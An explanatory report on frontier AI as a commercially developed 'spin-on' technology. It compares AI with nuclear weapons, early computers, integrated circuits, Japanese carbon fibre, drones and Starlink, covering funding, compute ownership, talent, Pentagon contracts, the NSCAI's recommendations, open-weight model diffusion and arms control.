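# Frontier AI as a spin-on technology: commercial origins and military consequences

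## What is spin-on, and what older pattern is AI said to reverse?

Spin-on is the movement of technology developed for civilian markets into military use. Spin-off is the movement of military technology into civilian use. Nuclear power and, in large part, the electronic computer began as spin-offs. Governments paid for the early work, mostly for military purposes, and civilian users came later. Many analysts say that artificial intelligence reverses this order. Private companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, for a commercial market, and armed forces adopt them afterwards. Public money did, however, support much of the early academic research.

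A government that pays for a technology from the start can usually decide what the technology must do, who may know how it works and who may buy it, while one that arrives later, as one customer among many, has to bargain for those things. How far this holds varies by case, and the atomic bomb and the computer, which people often cite together as examples of the older pattern, differ a good deal from each other.

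### Dual-use, and why it has no direction

White, Bell and colleagues (1996), in *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues*, define both words roughly as above. They wrote for a research agency of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. Spin-on appealed to them partly because commercial technology could make military equipment cheaper as well as better.

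A third term, dual-use, causes more confusion. *Beyond Spinoff*, a 1992 book by John Alic and co-authors, defines dual-use technology as "technology that has both military and commercial applications". Congress wrote a similar definition into law the same year. Neither definition specifies which application comes first. As Bailey (1993) explains in *Dual Use Technology*, either side may develop the technology first, or the two may develop it together. A reactor, a memory chip and a chatbot can all be dual-use, but the label doesn't indicate who paid for them or who could refuse to sell them.

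Bailey, a US Air Force colonel, also doubted that spin-off had ever been as free and effortless as officials imagined. In her reading of the history, little technology moved from military to civilian use without people working hard to transfer it. Spin-on also takes hard work.

### Japan and the golf club

The word "spin-on" came into wider use in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during an American debate about Japan. Between 1978 and 1986, Japanese firms raised their share of the world semiconductor market from 28 to 45 per cent, while the American share fell from 54 to 43, according to Vogel's *Japanese High Technology, Politics, and Power* (1989). The Pentagon already relied heavily on Japanese components, especially memory chips. Vogel expected Japan's own defence contractors to benefit increasingly from "spin-ons" from the commercial economy. Jay Stowsky, a member of the same Berkeley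 research group, named both directions in the title of his paper *From Spin-Off to Spin-On*, which the university's online archive lists under 2005, the year it was uploaded.

In *Rich Nation, Strong Army*, the political scientist Richard Samuels (1994) argues that from 1868 to 1945 Japan developed technology to strengthen its armed forces, and that its postwar planners reversed this by putting commercial technology first. They still saw technology as a matter of national security, and thought that a country that could make advanced products of any kind could also make weapons if it had to.

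Carbon fibre is a clear example of spin-on. According to Samuels (2006) in *Give & take*, Japanese manufacturers first made graphite fibre in large volumes for tennis rackets and golf clubs. Producing at that volume taught them to make the material consistently and cheaply while keeping up with a demanding civilian market. They then found that they could meet military standards of performance and reliability, often at lower cost, and applied their manufacturing skill to military aerospace. Vogel's list of Japanese dual-use technologies pairs Toray's carbon-fibre composites with the XT-4, a military training aircraft.

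Samuels reports that Japanese firms later built composite wings for Boeing's 787 airliner, and he credits this partly to Boeing's experience with the F-2, a Japanese fighter derived from the American F-16. A skill learned on sports goods was thus used in military aircraft, and that military work then helped bring it into a civilian airliner.

American firms also had large civilian markets, but Friedman and Samuels (1993), in *How to Succeed without Really Flying*, argue that this happened in Japan because firms there shared equipment between military and civilian production. By 1966 more than 80 per cent of the equipment that Japanese firms used to make military products also made civilian ones. The big American contractors kept their defence work separate, partly because secrecy rules required it, and Friedman and Samuels suggest "spin-away" as a better name for the result. American spending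 on military research was then about fifty times Japan's, yet Japanese firms matched or beat American ones in many dual-use fields.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the Japanese case. Japan could put defence second because the United States guaranteed its security, as Samuels acknowledges, and by 2006 he thought the evidence on how freely knowledge moved inside Japanese firms was mixed. Good components alone are not enough to build a fighter, and Vogel noted that Japan still trailed badly in jet engines and in assembling whole weapon systems. Carbon fibre did not come purely from the market either. State laboratories, including a Japanese government institute in Osaka and Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, did some of the formative research around 1960, before anyone sold carbon-fibre golf clubs.

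### The bomb

Nuclear technology is the purest case of the older pattern. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Private companies did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plant and everything it produced, and was the only customer.

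Congress made this arrangement permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to own all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the facilities for producing it. Inventors could not patent atomic weapons. Information about weapons, making fissionable material and using it for power was secret unless the commission released it. Companies could not lawfully build power reactors of their own.

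Civilian nuclear power was a spin-off from the Navy's reactor programme. Under Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission had Westinghouse develop a compact reactor cooled by pressurised water for the submarine *Nautilus*, which first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The same group then adapted an aircraft carrier design into the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity at the end of 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. The commission owned the reactor and a local utility ran the station. The spin-off also needed an act of Congress, which in 1954 loosened the state's monopoly by letting private firms own reactors under licence.

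### The computer and the chip

Computers also began with military money, though far less of it. The US Army paid for ENIAC, generally considered the first fully electronic American digital computer, to calculate artillery firing tables. It cost about $750,000, less than a two-thousandth of what the bomb cost. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) cites a count of at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955.

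This spending helped the computer industry grow. In the 1950s IBM supplied more than fifty large computers for SAGE, a network that linked radar and computers to defend North America against Soviet bombers. From 1949 to 1959 federal funds covered 59 per cent of the combined computer research of seven leading companies, including IBM. Even the 650, IBM's great commercial success of the decade, relied partly on expected government demand. When IBM decided to go ahead with it, the company forecast 250 sales, 50 of them to federal agencies, and it eventually sold 1,800. By 1966 federal agencies had no more than a tenth of the computers installed in the United States.

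The American military wanted knowledge of the computer to spread, unlike knowledge of the bomb. Minutes of a 1945 meeting at the Army's ballistics laboratory record a proposal to declassify ENIAC's logical design completely once the machine worked. A report on its successor, EDVAC, circulated so widely that Army patent lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable. Mowery attributes this openness, which the British and Soviet militaries did not share, to a belief that the armed forces would need the support of a whole industry.

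The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of semiconductor, complicates the story further. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own programme for shrinking electronics, but Kilby's device fitted none of them, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988). The government contributed as a buyer. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, declined to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers, but NASA chose them in 1962 for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon followed with the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

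Slomovic gives the purchases year by year:

| Year | Federal share of US integrated-circuit shipments | Bought by the federal government ($ million) | Total US shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

These shares include NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission and other civilian agencies, so they are slightly wrong as military shares, though people often quote them that way. The government figures for the first three years are estimates. Mowery reproduces another series that puts the 1965 share at only 55 per cent. Both series fall steeply, and Mowery's reaches 10 per cent by 1978.

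The government's share of the market fell even though its purchases grew nearly thirtyfold in six years, because the market grew almost eightyfold, in large part thanks to early government orders. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of making these early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 per cent. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would bring unit cost down to between 3 and 11 per cent of its starting level. Government orders for missiles paid for the expensive early production of chips, much as golfers' purchases did for carbon fibre. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce estimated that $2 million of initial government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development. Noyce ran the semiconductor division at Fairchild, a leading supplier, so he was not a neutral judge, but he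 too thought the military's support had stimulated more company research than it had paid for directly.

Once civilian buyers dominated, chip firms designed for them. Military orders were smaller and less predictable, and they required tolerance of extreme temperatures and radiation, special reliability tests, and a promise to keep supplying the same part for the life of a weapon. By the 1970s, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones. The Pentagon tried to catch up with a programme for very high-speed circuits, which was initially budgeted at about $200 million but cost nearly $900 million over ten years. While it was under way, Slomovic found that the contractors had met the first technical goals but that only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting the new chips. Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives and showed how little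 influence the government had left in the chip market.

The alternative was to buy commercial products. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. A military receiver for satellite navigation would have cost $34,000 and taken about eighteen months to arrive. The Pentagon instead bought commercial receivers for $1,300 each, which were available immediately and weighed about a sixth as much, and accepted somewhat lower performance. The satellites were the Pentagon's own, so the military was buying civilian products that had spun off from its own system.

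### Four questions for any technology

Spin-off and spin-on are really summaries of several facts that need not go together. Four questions separate them.

| | The bomb | The early computer | Carbon fibre in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for development? | The US government | Mostly the US government, with a growing share from companies | Companies, for volume production; state laboratories, for some early research |
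| Who holds the know-how? | The state, under secrecy law, with contractors it controls | Universities and companies, with much of it published | Manufacturers such as Toray |
| Who was the first large customer? | The US armed forces | The US armed forces and other federal agencies | Makers of sports goods |
| Who set the specifications? | The Army and its scientists | The military at first, then increasingly business buyers | Civilian markets at first; military buyers later added their own |

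The atomic bomb is unusual because the government paid for the invention, held the know-how, was the only customer and set the requirements. For the integrated circuit, these roles were divided. Texas Instruments and Fairchild paid for the inventions and their engineers held the know-how, although the military made suppliers share enough of it for a second company to produce an identical part. The government was the only customer at first, and chipmakers worked to its requirements for weight, heat and reliability. Within about fifteen years, commercial buyers had become the main customers and were setting the requirements.

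## How far does frontier AI fit the description?

In the strongest form of the claim, frontier AI is the opposite of the atomic bomb on all four questions. On this view, companies paid for it and hold the know-how. Their first large customers were civilians, and civilian demand set the specifications. The armed forces got involved late and had too little money to change much.

Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, comes close to describing AI as a spin-on in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. He contrasts technologies that the US government funded for national security with AI, which industry mostly funds for civilian uses. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* (2020) also treats AI as a spin-on. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, compare when companies became involved in nuclear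 energy and AI. With nuclear energy, academics had the first ideas, the government built the bomb, and companies came in a decade later. With AI, companies are in the lead while people are still finding out what the technology can do and how it can go wrong.

### Who pays

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the company's securities filing of 2 November. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term purchases of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly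 revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising businesses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Google's planned capital spending for the year at $195–205 billion and Meta's at $135–145 billion. Adding Amazon and Microsoft brings the total to $720–740 billion.

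The US government spends far less on AI research. The White House requested $2.8 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). That includes the AI portions of programmes in other fields, such as robotics. Programmes mainly about AI account for $1.83 billion, down from an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025. The Pentagon's share of the $1.83 billion is $582 million, including $242 million for DARPA, its agency for high-risk research.

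Google alone plans to spend more on buildings and equipment in 2026 than the White House requested for all federal research and development, military and civilian. The Congressional Research Service puts that request at about $181.4 billion.

These sums measure different things. Capital spending buys data centres, which also run search engines, online shops and business software, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The federal figure covers research and leaves out much of what agencies spend on using AI. But even if only a tenth of the four companies' capital spending was related to frontier models, that tenth would still be about 26 times the federal request for AI research.

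The American state could probably still afford to build frontier models itself. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the same budget proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is about 3 per cent of that proposed defence budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies, partly because such a project might be more secure and more legitimate than one run by a company or a single state. So far Washington has preferred to let companies pay, but it could reconsider.

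### Who owns the computers

As recently as 2019, the US government owned the most powerful known AI computer, Summit at Oak Ridge. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, classified each by owner, and added up the chips' theoretical performance. They included only machines that had chips suited to training large models and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine at the time.

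On this count, companies' share rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the combined share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The rest had mixed ownership, a category that includes private projects with more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so one more large machine could noticeably change the shares. They think the survey may understate the shift, because governments tend to publicise their machines more than companies do. Secret government machines, which outsiders cannot count, would bias the survey in the opposite direction.

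A newer estimate starts from chip sales instead of known machines. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. The other 29 per cent of compute includes chips belonging to smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms, so it does not measure public ownership.

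The largest machine in the 2025 survey was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus was nearly fourteen times as powerful as Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine that led the world in 2022 and 2023 and had the power of about 14,600 H100s. It was between four and five times as powerful as El Capitan, which had by then replaced Frontier as the largest laboratory machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses El Capitan for nuclear weapons work. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly equal to an H100 on the manufacturers' figures.

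Companies have pulled further ahead since. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the margins of error are wide. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, mainly from large cloud companies. The state owns only a small share of compute, so it would have to rent to work at frontier scale, but it can do so from the same companies.

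### Who holds the know-how

Industry has come to hire most new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 reports that in 2011 about 41 per cent of them took jobs in industry and 42 per cent stayed in academia. By 2022 the figures were 71 and 20 per cent, and only around one in a hundred went into government.

Pay is one reason. The main federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 a year in 2025. That summer, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Such offers are extremely rare, but a government laboratory couldn't pay even a small fraction of that amount.

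The labs have also become more secretive. Google researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor the amount of compute used to train it. The US Army was more open about the design of its early computers. However, some companies release their models for anyone to download, so not all of the know-how is secret.

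Belfield compares the supply chains for AI and nuclear technology. Each item that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making frontier AI depend on one to three companies. He expected training costs to put frontier models out of reach of almost every company. "The private sector" in this case means a few very large firms and the labs that rent computing power from them.

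### How much the Pentagon matters as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract with a ceiling of $200 million. Set against Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, this is

$200 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 1.2 per cent.

Even that overstates the Pentagon's importance, because the ceiling covers two years and the revenue covers three months. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 per cent of revenue. Anthropic took in $200 million roughly every 26 hours in the third quarter. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, three times the ceiling.

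The Pentagon was a more important customer for Anthropic when it signed the contract. In the third quarter of 2025, $25 million would have been about 1.8 per cent of the company's $1.4 billion revenue. The contract's share of revenue fell by more than nine-tenths within a year only because other customers bought so much more.

Early chipmakers depended on the government in a way Anthropic never has. Federal agencies bought every American integrated circuit in 1962 and still bought 37 per cent in 1968. The government would have to spend about $25 billion a year with Anthropic to account for 37 per cent of the company's revenue today. That is around nine times the government's entire request for AI research.

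The calculation compares a single contract with one lab to figures for a whole industry, and it omits civilian agencies and any military use of Claude through other contractors. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 1.5 per cent. A better reason for caution is that a government can influence a company's other customers. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon, which became public in early 2026, could lead customers to delay or avoid buying its products.

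Civilian customers also have more influence than military ones over what the labs build. Gertz and Kilcrease identify four markets for AI companies: businesses, consumers, governments, and the companies' own internal use. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and in 2025 the company divided its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research. Governments can ask for special versions of a model, but its general abilities come from research that companies fund with other markets in mind. Some of what businesses want, such as reliable coding and protection of confidential data, is also useful to armies.

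### The government paid first

A serious objection to calling frontier AI a spin-on technology is that the US government, and the military in particular, supported AI for decades before it made anyone much money. In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units). During the 1960s DARPA's predecessor supported the main American AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. From 1983 DARPA spent about $1 billion over a decade on Strategic Computing, a programme meant to produce intelligent machines for the armed forces. The Office of Naval Research also supported the work in the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, still the basic method for training neural networks.

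The infrastructure has a similar history. The military paid for most of the first American computers. DARPA built the network that grew into the internet, and the National Science Foundation extended it to universities across the country. The internet later supplied most of the text used to train language models. On this view, frontier AI is a spin-off of military-funded technology, and the military is now buying it back.

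Public money helped start the field, but companies built the frontier models. This report treats a technology as commercial or governmental in origin according to who paid to make it work, and the same standard fits the atomic bomb. European academics did much of the early work on nuclear fission, but the bomb is considered a government project because the US government paid to turn the idea into a working weapon. Companies paid for the equivalent step in frontier AI. Google employed most of the people who designed the transformer, and OpenAI and its investors paid to scale it up.

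Not all of the public money was American or military, either. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, left Carnegie Mellon for Canada the following year, partly because he didn't want to rely on Pentagon funding. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, and the result persuaded much of the industry to invest. They trained the network on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards, which were cheap and powerful because gamers had paid for their development.

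The objection still rules out the strongest version of the claim. Companies did not create frontier AI from nothing, and they still recruit people trained at publicly funded universities. The White House says federal AI research "intentionally complements" industry's work. Yet it proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's AI programme from $549 million in 2025 to $412 million in 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) describes a large new programme to apply AI to science, but the money is to come from existing agencies while total federal research funding falls. If the next breakthrough needs decades of unprofitable research, as neural networks did, it's not clear who will pay for it.

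Governments also help the labs today. Congress approved subsidies for chip factories in 2022, and in 2025 the federal government began programmes to support very large data-centre sites, where electricity is the main constraint. The government also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which holds back Chinese competitors, though American chipmakers also lose customers. Gertz and Kilcrease want Washington to go further and use access to American chips and approvals for new data centres to win commitments on safety and security.

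This help gives the government bargaining power beyond what it gets from its purchases, but doesn't make it the main investor or customer. The closest precedent is postwar Japan's support for its commercial industries.

### The same pattern in China

Companies build the leading models in China too. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is best known for online shopping. These firms look broadly like American ones in who paid for the work, who holds the know-how and who the first customers were.

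The Chinese state is much more closely involved, however. SCSP (2024), a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the Chinese government was raising its research spending, subsidising computing power and giving companies data to train on. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, and a 2017 law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Chinese firms have far less room than American ones to refuse a government contract or challenge the government in court, so commercial development in China may not produce the same bargaining between companies and the military.

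The figures on ownership are weaker for China. Pilz and colleagues found that the country had about 15 per cent of the AI computing power in their survey in March 2025, against about 75 per cent for the United States. China's share in their data rose from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 and then fell, but they weren't sure whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data. The Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers chips sold to companies based in China and leaves out smuggled ones. A chip sold to China Mobile, a state-controlled telephone company, would count as company-owned. The line between public and private ownership, which is fairly clear for Oak Ridge and xAI, is harder to draw in China.

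### Drones and satellite internet

AI is one of several recent spin-ons. Bowne mentions small drones and satellites among the modern technologies that helped Ukraine defend itself after Russia's invasion in 2022. Both sides flew camera drones from DJI, a Chinese company that had sold them to photographers and hobbyists. Ukrainian units communicated through Starlink, the satellite internet service that SpaceX had begun selling to households less than two years earlier.

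| | Frontier AI | Small camera drones | Starlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for development? | Companies and their investors, after decades of public research | Companies such as DJI | SpaceX and its investors, though NASA contracts helped pay for its rockets |
| Who holds the know-how? | A few labs, with some models free to download | Many manufacturers and hobbyists | SpaceX |
| Who was the first large customer? | Consumers and businesses | Photographers and hobbyists | Households |
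| Who set the specifications? | Mostly consumers and businesses | Consumers; soldiers then modified the drones | Mostly civilian users; a military version followed |

All three depend on earlier public work. Camera drones find their position with GPS, a military system, and SpaceX might not have survived 2008 without a $1.6 billion NASA contract to carry cargo to the space station. Frontier AI is at least as good an example of spin-on as Starlink when judged by who paid for the product itself. It's unusual mainly for its cost and range of uses. The same model can write software, summarise intelligence reports and help plan an operation.

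An army that buys drones can modify them, take them apart and eventually make its own, as Ukraine has done. But a Starlink terminal is useless if SpaceX cuts off the service. Most frontier models are closer to Starlink, because the lab keeps the model and sells access to it, although an army can run a downloadable model on its own computers.

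## What military consequences did analysts draw, and were they right?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) gave the fullest official account of what commercial leadership in AI meant for the American military. According to its *Preface*, Congress created the temporary body in 2018 and asked it how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence needs. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. Other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business.

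### "AI-ready" by 2025

NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" in its summary. The summary described spin-on without using the word. Companies and universities led in AI, and the government had to catch up. Two months earlier, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) had said that federal agencies trailed "the commercial state of the art" in most kinds of AI, even routine office automation. The *Final Report* warned that America's military-technical advantage "could be lost within the next decade" unless the armed forces adopted AI faster.

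The NSCAI's main remedy was an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report, defined this as military personnel having basic digital skills, and the software and infrastructure to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. To find the people, the commission proposed a degree-granting academy for government technologists, a civilian reserve of industry experts, and a digital corps modelled on the Army Medical Corps. It urged the Pentagon to adopt "proven commercial AI applications" for administrative work, and Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

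### Who stood to gain

Several members worked for companies that could expect to sell the government what the Commission recommended. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made this complaint in *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), pointing out that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly competed for defence contracts and that Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told Tech Policy Press that the members were "basically current and former CEOs and other senior managers of big tech companies". That is an overstatement, since the 15 members also included former officials, academics and a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but Schmidt and the four serving executives did make up a third of the Commission.

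Horvitz replied to the charge of bias at the meeting where the Commission approved the report. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), he said that the Commission had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained on recommendations about the government's relations with industry. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that he and Moore both abstained on chapters 2 and 11. Those were the right chapters to avoid, because in the draft, chapter 2 contains the advice to buy commercial AI and chapter 11 covers public investment in AI innovation.

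The Commission was also less open than it later claimed. In the preface, its members call transparency a guiding principle and mention more than 2,500 pages of released material. Winters notes that the Commission at first refused to open its meetings and records, and opened them after his organisation sued and won a court order.

The advice may still have been good. The Pentagon was behind, and people who had run large technology companies were well placed to see it. The conflict of interest matters most for the Commission's advice on how much public money should go to AI, which the government mostly ignored. The Commission wanted funding to double every year to reach $32 billion in 2026, which meant starting from $2 billion in 2022. The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research that year, but the yearly doubling did not follow. The White House request for 2026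 was less than a tenth of the target, even with the Pentagon's research included.

Private money filled much of the gap. The Commission's final report had warned, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, that "even large tech firms cannot be expected to compete with the resources of China". But five years later, four American companies planned to spend more than twenty times the Commission's $32 billion on buildings and equipment in a single year. The members were right about who led in AI but badly underestimated how much those companies would invest. Corporate data centres still don't replace the other things the public money would have funded, such as access to computing power for universities.

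### Does commercial AI spread faster?

Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would have the resources to make the biggest breakthroughs. They also described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", and predicted that terrorists and criminals would combine AI software with drones from ordinary shops. Both can be true, because making a breakthrough takes far more computing power and data than using the result. If military advantage depends on breakthroughs, a country with the leading labs can stay ahead for a long time, but if most of the useful tools are available to everyone, the advantage goes to whichever army uses them best.

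In a 2018 article for the *Texas National Security Review*, which the Commission cited in its draft, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had argued that how long a country keeps a military lead in AI depends on how closely military uses resemble civilian ones. Companies sell across borders, hire from one another and often publish their methods, so other countries can buy or copy what they make. Horowitz therefore expected algorithms to spread quickly when armies and businesses need much the same ones, leaving the first army to adopt them with only a short advantage. He thought a pioneer could keep its lead for longer in military uses with no civilian counterpart, such as managing a battle.

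Open-weight models are the best test so far of analysts' predictions. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone download the model, run it and train it further. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. They trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, which was meant to help gather and process intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it against the Chinese army. The company dismissed Llama 2 as outdated, and within days it announced that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama.

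Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and the Chinese paper appeared in June 2024, so the transfer took less than a year. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed four years, spies and a huge industrial programme to copy the American bomb. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single data-centre chip.

ChatBIT is nevertheless weak evidence of a military advantage. The researchers reported that it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Reuters could not establish that any unit was using it. China also needs American weights less now. DeepSeek releases its own models for free, and in early 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said used one of them. Countries without strong labs probably gain more from free models than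 China does.

Horowitz was therefore right about how fast published models spread. The evidence supports him less on frontier models, because most American labs keep their weights private and an army that obtained them would still need a great many chips to run them for a large force. Drones offer better evidence than language models of how long an advantage lasts in war. In 2024, Russian forces began flying drones that jamming can't stop because they are guided through long fibre-optic cables. Ukrainian units were flying their own within about a year.

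### Is arms control harder when companies lead?

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that AI would be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise their reasons in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Governments built nuclear weapons, but companies lead AI development, and in competing for dominance they may give too little weight to the national interest. AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, without the large physical plants that nuclear weapons require. It also changes so fast that a treaty might be out of date by the time diplomats finished negotiating it.

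The claim about small laboratories does not describe frontier AI well, because the leading labs need data centres that are difficult to hide and depend on very few suppliers. In those respects AI may be easier to monitor than nuclear technology. Monitoring becomes harder after training, because anyone with the weights can copy them and inspectors cannot count the copies.

Verifying limits on AI is equally hard whether a company or a government owns the model. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with verifying the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can reliably show what harm a neural network might cause.

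How much private ownership matters depends on what a treaty limits. A rule about how armed forces use AI binds governments directly. The Commission recommended seeking commitments from China and Russia that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision, which required no company's signature. The Commission opposed a global ban on AI-enabled weapons, and VentureBeat reported that its members expected China and Russia to ignore any promise they made. That distrust between states would remain even if governments owned every lab.

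A treaty limiting how powerful a model anyone may train would require each government to pass laws binding its own companies and to let inspectors into private data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a precedent. International inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under the treaty, and the American chemical industry supported it. Kissinger and Allison were right that private companies' lead in AI adds a party to the negotiation, but this looks like a smaller obstacle than verification or mistrust.

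### Why civilian technology is hard to use in war

All these arguments depend on armies being able to turn commercial AI into military capability. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on military innovation, argued in a 2019 *Global Policy* article on autonomous weapons that people overestimate how easily civilian innovation moves into weapons. Armed forces have needs that civilian designers don't plan for. Military and commercial organisations also work differently, with their own rules on purchasing, secrecy and intellectual property, and some companies and engineers don't want to work on weapons.

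Self-driving vehicles show the technical problem of adapting commercial AI for military use. A driverless taxi can rely on detailed maps, marked roads and other drivers who mostly want to avoid a crash. A military vehicle may have to cross mud without satellite navigation while an enemy tries to blind or fool its sensors. Developers have to redo much of the engineering, and civilian customers won't pay for it.

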